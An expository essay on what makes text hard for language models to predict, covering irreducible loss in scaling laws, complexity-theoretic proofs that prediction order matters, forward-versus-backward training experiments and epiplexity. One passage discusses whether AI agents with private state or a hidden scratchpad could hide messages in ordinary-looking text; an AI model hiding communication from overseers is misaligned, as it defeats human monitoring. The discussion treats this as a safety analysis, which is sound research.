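When someone reports a die roll in a forum post, the number has 2.58 bits of entropy and is hard to predict because information is missing. A physicist with exact measurements of the throw might have predicted it, but those measurements aren't in the text. If a computer game rolled the die, the problem can change partway through from missing information to missing computation. A thousand rolls from a generator with a 64-bit seed have at most 64 bits of entropy in total, and the first 25 or so rolls use that up. From then on, anyone who knows the generator and can search the seeds can practically work out the later rolls from the earlier ones. A predictor that can't search the seeds still has a loss of 2.58 bits on every roll.

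On the night of a lottery draw, a model can't predict the result because it lacks the information. Afterwards the result may appear on hundreds of web pages, and a model that memorised one of them can predict the result on the others. The result therefore has 23.7 bits of entropy if we take the source to be lottery pages in general, but none if we take it to be pages about that particular draw.

Software download pages often list a file's digest so that users can check their copy, but the file isn't on the page. If nothing identifies its contents, the digest is as unpredictable as 256 coin flips, and knowing how to hash doesn't help. But if the page names a particular release of a public program, a predictor that had memorised the file could compute the digest, so predicting the digest takes both memory and computation. The digest of an empty file, which begins `e3b0c442`, appears often enough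 that a model can learn it.

The difficulty of predicting a far digit of pi is purely computational. Finzi and colleagues point out that a program can compute the binary digits of π/4, so no information is missing. A predictor without the time to run such a program can do no better than one chance in ten for each decimal digit, a loss of 3.32 bits. The digit is hard to predict because the forward computation is too long for a single pass, not because a function has to be inverted.

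An invented word such as Yudkowsky's "mongo" is hard to predict because of both missing information and missing computation. The three words before it leave many possibilities. The speaker's social media history would rule out some of them, but only for a predictor that could infer from it what kind of nonsense words the speaker likes. Nobody knows how many bits of the difficulty come from each source, because nobody knows the true probabilities.

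Tomorrow's news is also hard to predict because of a mix of missing information and missing computation that varies by story. Astronomers can calculate the time of an eclipse years ahead, so a predictor with the orbital data lacks only computation. The weather report is partly calculable. The outcome of a close election depends on people who haven't decided how to vote, and yesterday's newspapers don't contain their decisions. A better reasoner would still predict the outcome more accurately from the same polls, so even here some of the loss comes from missing computation.

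### What "irreducible loss" contains

Researchers often train a series of models of different sizes and fit a formula, called a scaling law, to their final losses. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced a model named Chinchilla, gives this one for a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens, in nats per token:

$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}.$$

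The last two terms shrink as the model and its corpus grow, but the constant, which researchers call the irreducible loss, stays the same. For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16. The unrounded terms sum to about 1.94, and the constant is 87% of that total.

The paper says that the constant "should correspond to the entropy of natural text". This follows if the constant is the loss of the best possible predictor with unlimited computation. But 1.69 comes from a fit to models of at most 16 billion parameters, and the fitted constant tends to include any loss that didn't shrink noticeably across those models. If none of them could invert SHA-256, the constant includes the loss on any phrases printed after their digests, as well as the loss on lottery numbers.

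A loss curve can't distinguish missing information from missing computation, even in principle. If one model trains on a million coin flips and another on a million bits that a pseudorandom generator stretched from a 256-bit seed, their loss curves must look alike, even though the first source has a million bits of entropy and the second has at most 256. If the curves differed reliably, the training run would be an efficient test for telling pseudorandom bits from random ones, and the definition of a pseudorandom generator rules out such a test.

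Finzi and colleagues saw such a curve in another experiment with rule 30. They applied the rule 48 times to a random row of 64 cells and trained models to predict the final row from the first. The first row determines the last, so the entropy is zero, but the loss did not fall as they added computation. The loss fell quickly to its optimum with rule 15, which is periodic, and kept falling slowly with the more complex rule 54. Someone who saw only the rule 30 curve would have concluded that the data was noise.

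Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) state in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* that the constant in a fitted scaling law can be read as the entropy of the data only if an infinitely large transformer, with unlimited data and computation, could model the data exactly. In their generated mathematics problems, each question determines its answer, so the answers have no entropy once the question is known. They still fitted constants of 0.28 nats per token when they varied model size and 0.14 when they varied computation, so these constants can't be the entropy of the answers. The test problems were harder than the training problems, which may partly explain the nonzero values.

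For images of 16 by 16 pixels, the estimates of the constant from dataset size and from computation were close, at 2,013 and 2,023 nats per image. This suggests that the constant is stable for this kind of model. It doesn't show that the constant is entropy, because a computational barrier common to all the models would affect both estimates.

The estimated irreducible loss also depends on the choice of formula. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) finds a sizeable irreducible loss with the formula from the Chinchilla paper and one near zero with a rival formula called Farseer. It favours a formula that allows zero, because a long enough stretch of code usually occurs only once in the corpus and so has only one continuation there. That argument is weak, since a long enough sequence of fair coin flips also usually occurs only once, and the next flip still has one bit of entropy.

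A loss that shrinks very slowly can also look constant. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) studies networks that compress a language model's internal activity and then reconstruct it. It reports that fits to the loss were substantially worse without an irreducible term, even though a large enough autoencoder can reconstruct its input perfectly. One suggested explanation is that part of the activity has little structure, and its reconstruction improves very slowly with size. On pure random noise, the loss fell with an exponent of about 0.04, which means that a network ten times larger removes only 9% of the loss. With the exponent of 0.26 found on real activity, it would remove 45%.

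More recent estimates put the loss of the best models close to the fitted constant. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates an irreducible loss of 0.593 bits per byte of text, compared with 0.638 for the best model it considers, Kimi-K2-Base. If the constant is entirely entropy, all but 7% of that model's loss is due to information missing from the text. If part of the constant is due to missing computation, the loss could fall by more than 7%, but not necessarily by training larger models of the same kind. These figures are for contexts of 512 bytes, and a longer context could lower the entropy itself.

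Whether a high loss comes from missing information or missing computation affects what a developer should do about it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) identifies the irreducible floor with conditional entropy, which scaling cannot lower. This is correct for the true floor, but when the fitted constant is above that floor, a scratchpad or a program that does the calculation might still reduce the loss. An experimenter who controls the source can check which is missing by changing the order of the text. Printing the phrase before its digest leaves the total entropy at 40 bits, so if a model's total loss falls from 296 bits to 40, the extra 256 bits were not due to missing information.

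## Proofs that left-to-right prediction can be harder than generation

The four-word phrases show a gap between writing and predicting for one hash function. Several theorems establish such a gap for every efficient model, meaning one whose computation grows no faster than a fixed power of the text's length. Each theorem depends on an unproved assumption, and some of these assumptions are safer than others.

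### A product before its factors

Suppose a program picks two random primes of the same length, $p$ and $q$, and prints them together with their product. It can print the three numbers in any order because it computes all three before printing. A model that writes one token at a time can write them in the order $p$, $q$, $pq$. To write a random prime digit by digit, it adds random endings to the digits written so far until the result is prime, then prints that prime's next digit. Once both primes are in the text, the model only has to multiply them.

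The order $pq$, $p$, $q$ is much harder. Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, credit this observation to a 2023 blog post by Gabriel Wu. Suppose an efficient model could write such lines with exactly the right probabilities. Then anyone could factor a product $N$ of two primes of this length:

1. Give the model the digits of $N$, as if it had just written them itself.
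2. Let it continue, drawing each token according to its probabilities.
3. Read off the next two numbers.

In the true lines, the two numbers after a product are always its factors, so a model with the right probabilities has to print them. Every step is efficient, so the whole procedure would be an efficient factoring algorithm, and nobody knows of one for ordinary computers. The program that wrote the lines doesn't need to factor because it keeps the primes in memory. The model carries nothing from one token to the next except the text, which at this point contains only $N$.

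A model with roughly the right probabilities could be used to factor numbers. Suppose its average loss on the two primes, given their product, is $\ell$ bits. On a line where the loss is $b$ bits, sampling from the model gives the right primes with probability $2^{-b}$. Since $2^{-b}$ is a convex function of $b$, the average of these probabilities is at least $2^{-\ell}$. A model with an average loss of 10 bits would therefore factor at least one product in 1,024. If no efficient algorithm can factor more than one in a million, every efficient model has an average loss of at least about 20 bits on the primes. An ideal predictor would have a loss of 1 bit, because it would be uncertain only about which prime comes first.

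Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, state a version of the result for sentences of the form "The prime factors of $m$ are $p_1 \times p_2$". They assume that, for long enough primes, every efficient algorithm fails to factor at least 99% of random products. They conclude that the statistical distance between an efficient model's output and the true sentences is at least 0.99. Statistical distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two sources give to the same set of texts. It ranges from 0 for identical sources to 1 for sources that never produce the same text.

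Their short proof covers a model with exact probabilities. An approximate model gains very little by printing mostly products that it can factor, because no product can add more to the overlap between the two sources than its share of the true sentences. If the model factors some product even once in a thousand tries, anyone could run it ten thousand times on that product and check each answer by multiplying. Such products therefore make up at most about 1% of the total and add at most about 1% to the overlap. The rest add at most another 0.1%, because the model factors them less than once in a thousand tries.

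Cao and Vempala's main theorem is compatible with this. It concerns recurrent networks, which read a text token by token and update a working memory as they go. They prove that training such networks to the lowest next-token loss for their size can produce a model whose text passes every small checker that looks at $k$ tokens at a time. A program that multiplies two factors and compares the result with $m$ is a small checker, so a strict enough version of the theorem would require the network to factor $m$. The theorem leaves time for this, because only the network's size grows as a power of $k$, while the bound on its running time grows faster than exponentially. The theorem also assumes that training finds the lowest loss.

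### Formulas before their solutions

A text can be easy to check and still hard to predict. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, proved this with strings that consist of a logical formula followed by values that make it true. One such string is an encoding of

$$(A_1 \lor \lnot A_2 \lor A_3) \land (A_1 \lor \lnot A_4)$$

followed by 1101, which makes the first, second and fourth variables true and the third false. Anyone can check the string quickly by substituting the values.

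Predicting the first digit after the formula is at least as hard as deciding whether a formula has any solution. Given any formula $\varphi$, we can write a new formula, "$B$ is false or $\varphi$ is true", where $B$ is a new variable that comes first in the list. The new formula always has solutions, because $B$ can be false, but it has one in which $B$ is true only if $\varphi$ has a solution. So the correct probability of a "1" straight after the new formula is above zero exactly when $\varphi$ has a solution. Deciding whether a given formula has a solution is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

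Lin and colleagues show that training doesn't remove this limit, even with unlimited computation and data, if the number of parameters grows no faster than some fixed power of the text's length. This result needs a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, because the parameters could store useful precomputed results. A model could avoid the limit if its number of parameters grew faster than any power of the length, since it could then look up the answers in a table. Even approximating the nonzero probabilities to within a constant factor is infeasible for some strings.

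This theorem covers the worst case, so it implies little about average loss. In the construction, each extra binary digit makes a string a third as likely, so short formulas make up most of the text, and a model could do well on average while failing on hard formulas. The theorem also compares predicting a string with checking it rather than writing it. The factoring argument is more relevant to training on both points, because it concerns random products and a program that can easily write them.

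### Prediction as order-preserving compression

Arithmetic coding can turn a good next-token model into a good compressor. Mazor and colleagues proved that a good compressor can also be turned into a good model if the compressor is monotone, meaning that whenever one text comes before another alphabetically, its code also comes before the other's code.

Arithmetic coding is monotone. It divides the line from 0 to 1 into intervals, one for each possible text in alphabetical order, with each interval's length equal to the text's probability. The code for a text is the binary digits of a point in its interval. An efficient model with an excess loss of $\delta$ bits therefore gives an efficient monotone compressor whose codes are on average at most $\delta + 2$ bits longer than the entropy.

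Conversely, a monotone compressor that averages $\delta$ bits above the entropy gives a model with an excess loss of at most $\delta$. The construction starts by feeding random bits to the decompressor. The decompressor outputs a text whose code is $L$ bits long with probability at least $2^{-L}$, so a model that used these output probabilities would have a loss of at most $L$ bits on that text.

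To compute next-token probabilities, the model still has to add up the probabilities of all the texts that begin with a given prefix. Because the compressor preserves alphabetical order, the random bit strings that decode to texts beginning with "the c" are all next to each other. A binary search finds the first and last of these strings, and the distance between them gives the total probability. The model does the same for "the ca" and divides the second total by the first to get the probability of "a" after "the c". If the compressor didn't preserve order, the bit strings for "the c" could be scattered anywhere, and adding up their probabilities might take exponentially long.

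### A seed printed after its output

Mazor and colleagues also show that the requirement that the compressor preserve order is necessary if one-way functions exist. Let $g$ be a pseudorandom generator that stretches a random seed $x$ of $n$ bits to $2n$ bits, and let the source print $g(x)$ followed by $x$. This text is easy to compress because the compressor can keep only $x$ and the decompressor can recompute $g(x)$. The code is $n$ bits long, which equals the entropy, but the compressor isn't monotone because $g$ doesn't preserve the order of the seeds.

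No efficient model comes close to this. For any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ and large enough $n$, every efficient model has an excess loss of at least $(1-\varepsilon)n$ bits. The proof turns a better model into a test that recognises the generator's output. Suppose a model had an excess loss below $0.9n$, and let $m(y)$ be the probability it gives to a string $y$ as the first $2n$ bits. By the chain rule, computing $m(y)$ takes only $2n$ next-bit probabilities. The test accepts $y$ if

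$$m(y) \ge 64 \cdot 2^{-2n},$$

or in other words if the model's loss on $y$ is at most $2n - 6$ bits.

- If $y$ is truly random, the test accepts it at most 1.6% of the time. The values of $m$ add up to 1 over the $2^{2n}$ possible strings, so at most one string in 64 can have 64 times the average probability.
- If $y$ is the generator's output, the test accepts it almost 5% of the time for large $n$. The entropy of $g(x)$ is at most $n$, so the model's average loss on it is below $n + 0.9n = 1.9n$. An average that low is possible only if a fraction of at least $(0.1n - 6)/(2n - 6)$ of the outputs have a loss of $2n - 6$ or less. With $n = 1{,}000$, that fraction is 4.7%.

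An efficient test breaks the generator if it accepts one source three times as often as the other, so no such model exists. For a smaller $\varepsilon$, the same proof works with a larger number in place of 64.

The proof doesn't use the seed printed at the end. The model already has its excess loss on the first $2n$ bits, before there is anything to invert, because it can't detect that they have only $n$ bits of entropy. Similarly, in the four-word example, a predictor that computes no hashes has 216 of its 256 bits of excess loss on the digest and only 40 on the phrase.

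With a 1,000-bit seed, a model that sees the seed first can reach the ideal loss of 1,000 bits by running the generator. If the seed comes last, a model that gives every bit even odds has a loss of 3,000 bits, and no efficient model can get much below 2,000 once $n$ is large enough for the theorem to apply.

### What would follow if one-way functions didn't exist

The gap depends entirely on one-way functions. Mazor and colleagues derive the converse from a 1989 theorem by Russell Impagliazzo and Michael Luby: if there were no one-way functions, then for every source that an efficient program can produce, there would be an efficient model with nearly ideal next-bit probabilities. (Strictly, there must also be no functions that are one-way at only infinitely many input lengths.)

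The source is a program that turns random bits $r$ into a text, which defines a function from $r$ to the first few bits of that text. To predict the next bit, the predictor inverts this function on the text so far to find random bits that would have made the program print it. It then runs the program on those bits and sees what comes next. It repeats both steps many times and counts how often the next bit is 1. An inverter might return the same $r$ every time, so Impagliazzo and Luby's function also outputs part of a random hash of $r$, which makes the inverter's answers vary.

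The resulting model's statistical distance from the ideal can be made smaller than any chosen inverse power of the text's length. This is weaker than a guarantee on the loss, since a model could still give a rare text almost no probability and have a huge loss on it.

Arnon and colleagues cite a similar 1990 result by Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin, that efficient token-by-token sampling is always possible if every efficient function is easy to invert on average. They call that hypothesis unreasonable because it would make cryptography impossible, though they don't rule it out.

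### Pseudoentropy and private memory

The results of Lin and Mazor and their colleagues concern models that compute a probability for each possible next token. Arnon and colleagues instead consider a "sequential sampler", which only has to draw each token given the text so far, using any efficient randomised method. It may also pass a small private state from one step to the next.

What samplers without private state can achieve depends on a quantity called next-block pseudoentropy. This is roughly the entropy each token appears to have to an efficient observer who has seen the true text before it, summed over all the tokens. For a million bits stretched from a 256-bit seed, it is about a million bits. Arnon and colleagues give a detailed proof of a result that goes back to Salil Vadhan and Colin Jia Zheng (2012): an efficient sampler with a small excess loss exists if and only if the gap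 between apparent and true entropy is small. This holds even if whoever builds the sampler knows everything about the source, so more training data or a better learning algorithm wouldn't close the gap.

Private state can make text harder to predict than to generate. A program that remembers a four-word phrase while it prints the digest has 40 bits of private state. Arnon and colleagues prove that a sampler with $k$ bits of private state can be replaced by a sampler with none, but the computation required grows roughly as $2^k$. The replacement runs the original's first step many times and keeps the runs whose first token matches the text. The private states of those runs are a sample of the states the original could be in after producing that token. The replacement then runs the second step from states drawn from this sample, again keeps the runs that match, and repeats this for each later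 token in the text so far.

For 10 bits of state this multiplies the work by about a thousand, and for 40 bits by about a trillion, the same factor as in the search for a four-word phrase. Any method that estimates the distribution of the hidden state from samples alone needs at least $\tfrac{3}{8} \cdot 2^k$ of them in the worst case. The paper doesn't prove a matching limit on the size of every stateless sampler, so one that works in some other way might be smaller.

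Ordinary language models have no private state in this sense, because the activations that a transformer stores between tokens are a function of the text so far. Arnon and colleagues suggest this could benefit safety, since two AI agents with very little private state and no secret agreed in advance could not use public-key methods to hide messages in ordinary-looking text. But the theorem applies only when the number of private bits is at most proportional to the logarithm of the text's length, and a chatbot with a hidden scratchpad has far more.

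### Inserting tokens anywhere

Some models, such as the Insertion Transformer that Mitchell Stern and colleagues introduced in 2019, can put the next token anywhere in the text instead of only at the end. For a one-way function $f$, such a model can easily produce $f(x)$ followed by $x$. It first writes a random $x$, then computes $f(x)$ and inserts it in front, bit by bit. It needs no private memory because $x$ is already in the text.

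A left-to-right sampler has to write $f(x)$ first. Arnon and colleagues prove that every efficient sampler of this kind without private state has an excess loss above $\log_2 n$ bits, where $n$ is the length of $x$. As with the primes, a sampler with an excess of $\log_2 n$ bits or less would invert $f$ with probability at least $1/n$. This bound is far lower than the one for $g(x)$ and $x$ because the proof uses only the assumption that $f$ is hard to invert, not that its output looks random.

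Writing the pair from right to left would also solve the problem. But when the text is only a pseudorandom generator's output, without the seed, no order fixed in advance helps. Insertion still works for a generator that Arnon and colleagues designed for the purpose. The sampler writes some random bits, computes a seed from the parities of groups of them, and appends the generator's output for that seed. It then inserts a new random bit on a randomly chosen side of each original bit. When an original bit and the one inserted beside it differ, a reader can't tell which is the original, so the finished text hides the seed. Under a stronger assumption, an ordinary program can also efficiently sample some sources that an insertion model can't.

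### Why a scratchpad helps with writing but not with prediction

A model with a hidden scratchpad can easily write a product before its factors. It picks two primes in the scratchpad, multiplies them there, prints the product, and then copies out the primes. The scratchpad serves the same purpose as the program's memory. A chatbot can likewise play Twenty Questions fairly by writing down an object in its scratchpad before the first question and checking every answer against it. Without a scratchpad, it has to work out after each question which objects are still consistent with its earlier answers.

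A text that somebody has already written is different, because the product in it came from that writer's primes. There are 1,061 four-digit primes, so if a model picks two at random in its scratchpad, it has about one chance in 563,000 of picking the pair behind a given product. With primes of several hundred digits, it has practically no chance. To find the probability of the printed text, it would have to consider every scratchpad $z$ that it could have written:

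$$P(\text{text}) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(\text{text} \mid z).$$

Lin and colleagues discuss this trade-off for models with hidden variables. Putting the hidden part before the visible text lets the model generate text from sources it otherwise couldn't, but the model can then no longer efficiently compute the probability of a given string. A hidden part at the end adds no power.

A scratchpad can still help with prediction if the model uses it to work on the text it has read. For example, the model could factor 6,895,601 by trying the primes in turn. This helps when the computation is too long for a single pass but feasible with more steps. The theorems still hold, because they already allow any polynomial amount of work before each token, including work on a scratchpad of polynomial length.

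### What the theorems leave open

All of these limits hold for large enough $n$, but none of the theorems specifies how large. They therefore imply nothing about how a trained factoring model would do on eight-digit products, which are easy to factor. Strictly speaking, they don't apply to SHA-256 either, because its output length is fixed. Real models may fail at much smaller sizes than the theorems require, because a single pass through a transformer does far less computation than polynomial time allows.

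The theorems also concern the best possible model of a given kind, whether or not training could find it. Learning is a further obstacle. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) recounts that, if one-way functions exist, small circuits can compute some functions that no efficient algorithm can learn from examples.

The theorems also don't measure any particular corpus. Mazor and colleagues designed their source to be almost entirely unpredictable to an efficient model. In a corpus of web pages and books, lines of this kind could be so rare that their excess loss would barely change the average loss.

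All of these limits depend on unproven assumptions, and a proof that P = NP would remove them all. The factoring argument is the most vulnerable, because a fast factoring algorithm would defeat it without breaking other one-way functions. The theorem about $g(x)$ and $x$ is safer, since it only needs some one-way function to exist. The theorem about formulas is the safest, because its assumption is true if some function stays hard to invert even with the help of precomputed results, and could be true even if there are no one-way functions.

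## Experiments on predicting text forwards and backwards

The theorems about prediction order concern sources designed to be hard to predict. Researchers have tested whether order also matters for ordinary writing by training the same model twice, once on normal text and once on the same text with its tokens reversed. By the chain rule, the lowest possible total loss is the same in both directions, so any difference between the two models' losses is a difference in their excess loss.

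### Reversed text in eleven languages

In 1951, Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of a text and, separately, the previous one. They found guessing backwards "subjectively much more difficult", but their scores were only slightly worse. *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler, 2024) reported the first careful measurement with large language models, using pairs of models trained on web text, one to predict forwards and the other backwards.

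The researchers cut the text into pieces of 256 tokens. The forward and backward models had the same architecture and settings and trained on the same pieces in the same order, but the tokens within each piece were reversed for the backward model. After training on about 27 billion tokens, the largest English models had losses of 2.880 nats per token forwards and 2.902 backwards. In French the losses were 2.788 and 2.862. The table shows how much higher the backward loss was at each model size.

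| Parameters | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 million | −0.33% | +0.15% |
| 13.7 million | +0.10% | +0.63% |
| 22 million | +0.11% | +1.49% |
| 55.6 million | +0.26% | +1.64% |
| 162 million | +0.49% | +2.07% |
| 405 million | +0.76% | +2.65% |

These gaps are small. The 405-million-parameter backward model did much better on English than the 162-million-parameter forward model, so size mattered far more than direction. Most of the figures each come from a single training run. When Papadopoulos and colleagues trained the Greek models four times, the losses varied by up to about 0.005 nats, which is more than the English gap at 13.7 or 22 million parameters. But the Greek gap was 0.069 nats, and the French and larger English gaps are also much larger than that variation.

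The backward model did worse than the forward model in all eight languages of the main comparison, and in Arabic, Hebrew and Tagalog, which the researchers added at reviewers' request. Tagalog usually puts the verb first, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on one kind of word order. Larger recurrent networks showed the gap too. The researchers had built the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, from text in its normal order, but building it from reversed text instead made almost no difference.

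The gap between forward and backward prediction grew as the context lengthened from 16 tokens to 512. This makes sense because with only two tokens, a model just has to learn how often each pair occurs, which is equally easy in both directions. The result suggests that the gap comes from relationships between distant parts of a text, but it doesn't show what those relationships are.

### Primes and their products

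Papadopoulos and colleagues also built a dataset for which they knew why one direction should be harder. Each line contains two different primes $p$ and $q$ below 100,000, with the smaller first, followed by the digits of their product in reverse order:

`00019 × 00023 ↔ 7340000000`

Reversing the digits makes multiplication easier for a forward model because carrying starts from the last digit. Each of the two symbols spans several tokens, which gives the model a few extra passes before it must produce the answer.

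There are 9,592 primes below 100,000, which make about 46 million pairs, so a line has 17.64 nats of entropy. A 405-million-parameter model was trained in each direction on 100 million lines. The table compares the models' losses, in nats, with those of a perfect predictor.

| Part of the line | Perfect, forwards | Model, forwards | Perfect, backwards | Model, backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller prime | 8.98 | 8.98 | 0 | 0.02 |
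| Larger prime | 8.67 | 8.67 | 0 | 8.41 |
| Product | 0 | 4.55 | 17.64 | 21.56 |
| Total | 17.64 | 22.20 | 17.64 | 29.99 |

(The paper's text gives the backward total as 30.2, but its figures for the parts add up to 29.99.)

The forward model predicted the primes perfectly and learned to multiply them imperfectly. The backward model had almost no loss on the smaller prime when given the product and the larger prime, so it could divide, but it could not factor the product. Its loss on the larger prime would have been 8.98 nats if it had ignored the product, and using the product reduced that loss by only 0.57 nats, or less than one bit.

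A model can achieve even that saving without factoring. The larger prime must lie between the square root of the product and 100,000, so the product's size already narrows the range. If we treat the primes as evenly spread, a predictor that uses only the product's size saves 0.58 nats on average. The backward model may therefore have learned nothing else about the factors.

The model also had 3.92 nats of excess loss on the product, before it had anything to factor. Its loss there was only 1.47 nats below the 23.03 nats of a model that gives every ten-digit string the same probability, so it had learned little about which numbers are products of two primes. Just knowing that nearly all such products end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 would lower the loss by 0.92 nats. The same problem is more extreme in Mazor and colleagues' theorem about a seed printed after its output, where most of the excess loss comes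 before the seed.

The experiment shows that this model didn't learn to factor small numbers in a few passes, which is a much weaker barrier than the one cryptography relies on. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that models of reasonable size probably can't represent a good backward predictor, because it would be an efficient factoring algorithm, but that argument applies to very large primes, not to the small ones used here. An ordinary computer can factor any of these products in a fraction of a second, with at most 9,592 trial divisions. And if the researchers drew the lines independently, most of the 46 million pairs appeared more than once, so a model with enough memory could have stored many of the answers.

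### The explanation by sparsity

Ordinary prose contains few products of primes, so Papadopoulos and colleagues propose another explanation for the gap in natural language. They suggest that the rules linking earlier text to later text are sparse, meaning that each part depends on only a few others, and that reversing these rules usually makes them less sparse.

A simple example uses strings of 20 bits, where $\oplus$ gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Suppose each line has random bits $x_1, \ldots, x_{20}$ followed by

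$$y_1 = x_1, \quad y_2 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad y_3 = x_2 \oplus x_3, \quad \ldots$$

Each $y$ depends on at most two of the $x$'s. In the backward direction, $x_2 = y_1 \oplus y_2$, $x_3 = y_1 \oplus y_2 \oplus y_3$, and so on up to $x_{20}$, which depends on all twenty $y$'s. A 20-by-20 table marking which input bits affect which output bits has 39 marks for the forward rule and 210 for the backward rule.

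When Papadopoulos and colleagues trained models on random 25-bit rules of this type, the models learned sparser rules more easily. In another test, they taught a forward and a backward model the same 20-bit rule, then changed a few entries in the rule's forward table and trained both models for another 400 steps. With six changes, the forward model's loss was 0.367 and the backward model's was 0.387. With two changes, the losses were 0.347 and 0.353, a difference smaller than the reported uncertainties.

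To explain why language would favour the forward direction, they imagine a speaker, Alice, who teaches Bob a new way of talking by giving examples. Bob predicts forwards and can learn a change only if it is sparse in that direction, so changes that are sparse only backwards don't spread. Over many generations, this would produce a language that is easier to predict forwards.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from artificial bit strings. Papadopoulos and colleagues didn't measure how sparse the rules of English or French are in either direction, and they leave open why the French gap is more than three times the English one. Standard algebra can also invert the bit-string rules quickly, so the backward model had difficulty learning an inverse that is easy to compute.

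The researchers also leave open whether a backward model of natural language does worse because it can't represent the right probabilities or because it has trouble learning them. If it only learns more slowly, more training should narrow its gap with the forward model. A second pass through the Greek text left the gap almost unchanged, but that is one test with one model size.

### A symmetry argument and a replication

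In a later theoretical paper, *Reversal Invariance*, Sahasrabudhe (2025) argues that the training objective does not depend on the direction of the text and predicts that matched forward and backward runs will have indistinguishable learning curves. This prediction conflicts with these measurements, and the paper reports no experiments.

The theorem behind this prediction about learning curves reverses both the text and the model's causal mask, which hides the tokens a transformer hasn't yet predicted. With both reversed, the model still predicts each token from the ones that came before it in the original text, and only the position numbers change. A real backward model keeps its mask and predicts each token from the ones that came after it in the original text. That is a different task, so the theorem doesn't support the prediction.

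Sahasrabudhe also correctly points out that the entropy is the same in both directions, although natural language looks very different in reverse. But text can look different in reverse without being harder to predict. For example, ABCABCABC never contains "BA" and its reversal contains it three times, but both are equally easy to learn.

The same example shows why researchers need to train a separate model for each direction. *Reversing the text is not reversing the path* (2026) discusses a measure that instead uses one model to score both a text and its reversal. A model trained only on ABCABCABC would give the reversal a very low probability, even though a model trained on the reversal would predict it perfectly.

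*LEDOM* (2025) reports a later result consistent with the original one: its reverse model learned more slowly than the forward model and finished with a higher training loss. The paper attributes this to the words before a token revealing more about it, on average, than the words after it. This can't be right as stated, because the paper itself accepts that the total entropy of a passage is the same in both directions. The average entropy per token must therefore be the same too, even though individual tokens can differ. But a limited model can use more of the available information in one direction than in the other.

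*Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers* (2025) points out that the prime dataset's forward and backward tasks differ in computational difficulty by design, whatever is true of language. The paper instead uses artificial pairs in which $A$ determines $B$ but each $B$ has $K$ possible $A$'s. An ideal predictor has no loss when predicting $B$ from $A$ and a loss of $\log K$ when predicting $A$ from $B$, so an experimenter can subtract the known entropy and compare only the excess loss.

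### Epiplexity

A model with a higher loss in one direction may have had a harder task and learned more from it. To measure learning separately from loss, Finzi and colleagues introduced epiplexity in January 2026. They take the program with the smallest sum of length and expected loss among all programs that run within $T$ steps. Its length is the epiplexity $S_T(X)$, which measures how much structure a predictor with this time limit can usefully learn. Its expected loss is the time-bounded entropy $H_T(X)$, which measures what remains unpredictable.

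A million coin flips have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because the best program is a short one that gives every bit a probability of 1/2. A million repetitions of "01" have little of either. Finzi and colleagues prove that a secure pseudorandom generator's output resembles the coin flips, with epiplexity of at most a constant plus a negligible term. They group this output with hashes and the random API keys in configuration files. By this measure, a model learns almost nothing from text that is completely infeasible to invert, however much that text adds to the loss.

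Nobody can search all programs, so the researchers train neural networks and estimate the length of the learned program from the training run. The simplest method, prequential coding, uses the area between the loss curve and the final loss as the estimate. If a model's loss falls in a straight line from 10 bits per token to 4 over a million tokens, that area is a triangle of 3 million bits, or 375 kilobytes. The estimate is usually far smaller than the file that stores the model's parameters.

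A stricter method, requential coding, trains a student model on text sampled from a teacher model and counts the bits needed to describe the difference between their predictions at each step. It produces an actual code for the student with a known running time, but takes two to ten times as long as ordinary training. Prequential estimates were usually several times larger than requential ones on the datasets that Finzi and colleagues compared, but the two methods ranked the datasets similarly.

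Epiplexity is their answer to three results in information theory that are correct for predictors with unlimited computation but seem to conflict with experience:

- **Deterministic processing can't create information.** But AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself, started with little more than the rules and ended with megabytes of learned strategy.
- **The order of the data doesn't change the total information.** But models find text easier to predict forwards, and cryptography relies on functions that are easy in only one direction.
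- **The process that generated the data is already the best model of it.** So a model that only matches its data should have no reason to learn anything that the process lacked.

With limited computation, none of these holds in general. A pseudorandom generator is a counterexample to the first, because its output has far more time-bounded entropy than its seed. The cellular automata that Finzi and colleagues ran for 48 steps show that deterministic rules can also create structure. Rule 54 produced substantial epiplexity and time-bounded entropy, while the output of rule 30, which is just as short, was effectively noise for the models and had almost no epiplexity.

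### Chess games with the final position first

Finzi and colleagues prove that the order of data can create a gap like those in the theorems about left-to-right prediction. Let $X$ be a random string of $n$ bits and $Y = f(X)$, where $f$ is a one-way function that gives every string a different output. Predicting $Y$ and then $X$ leaves more time-bounded entropy than predicting $X$ and then $Y$, by an amount that grows faster than $\log n$. They also saw a gap in an experiment with eight steps of the cellular automaton rule 30. A transformer reached the ideal loss when it read the starting row first, but its loss stayed above the ideal when it read the result first.

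Their chess experiment is closer to natural data. They took games from Lichess, a free chess website, and wrote each as a list of moves and a description of the final position. If the moves come first, a model can work out the position by following them. If the position comes first, the model has to predict a game that leads to it. They trained models of 1 million to 160 million parameters on 5 billion tokens in each order.

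The position-first format produced a higher loss and a higher epiplexity, except at small computing budgets, where the two formats gave similar results. Finzi and colleagues suggest that small models learned only surface patterns common to both formats, while larger ones needed a better understanding of the board to predict the moves.

To test whether this extra structure was useful, they took two 10-million-parameter models, one trained on each format, and trained them further on 50,000 examples of two new tasks. The models did about equally well at solving difficult chess puzzles, but the one trained on the position-first format was clearly more accurate at sorting positions into nine classes by which side was ahead and by how much.

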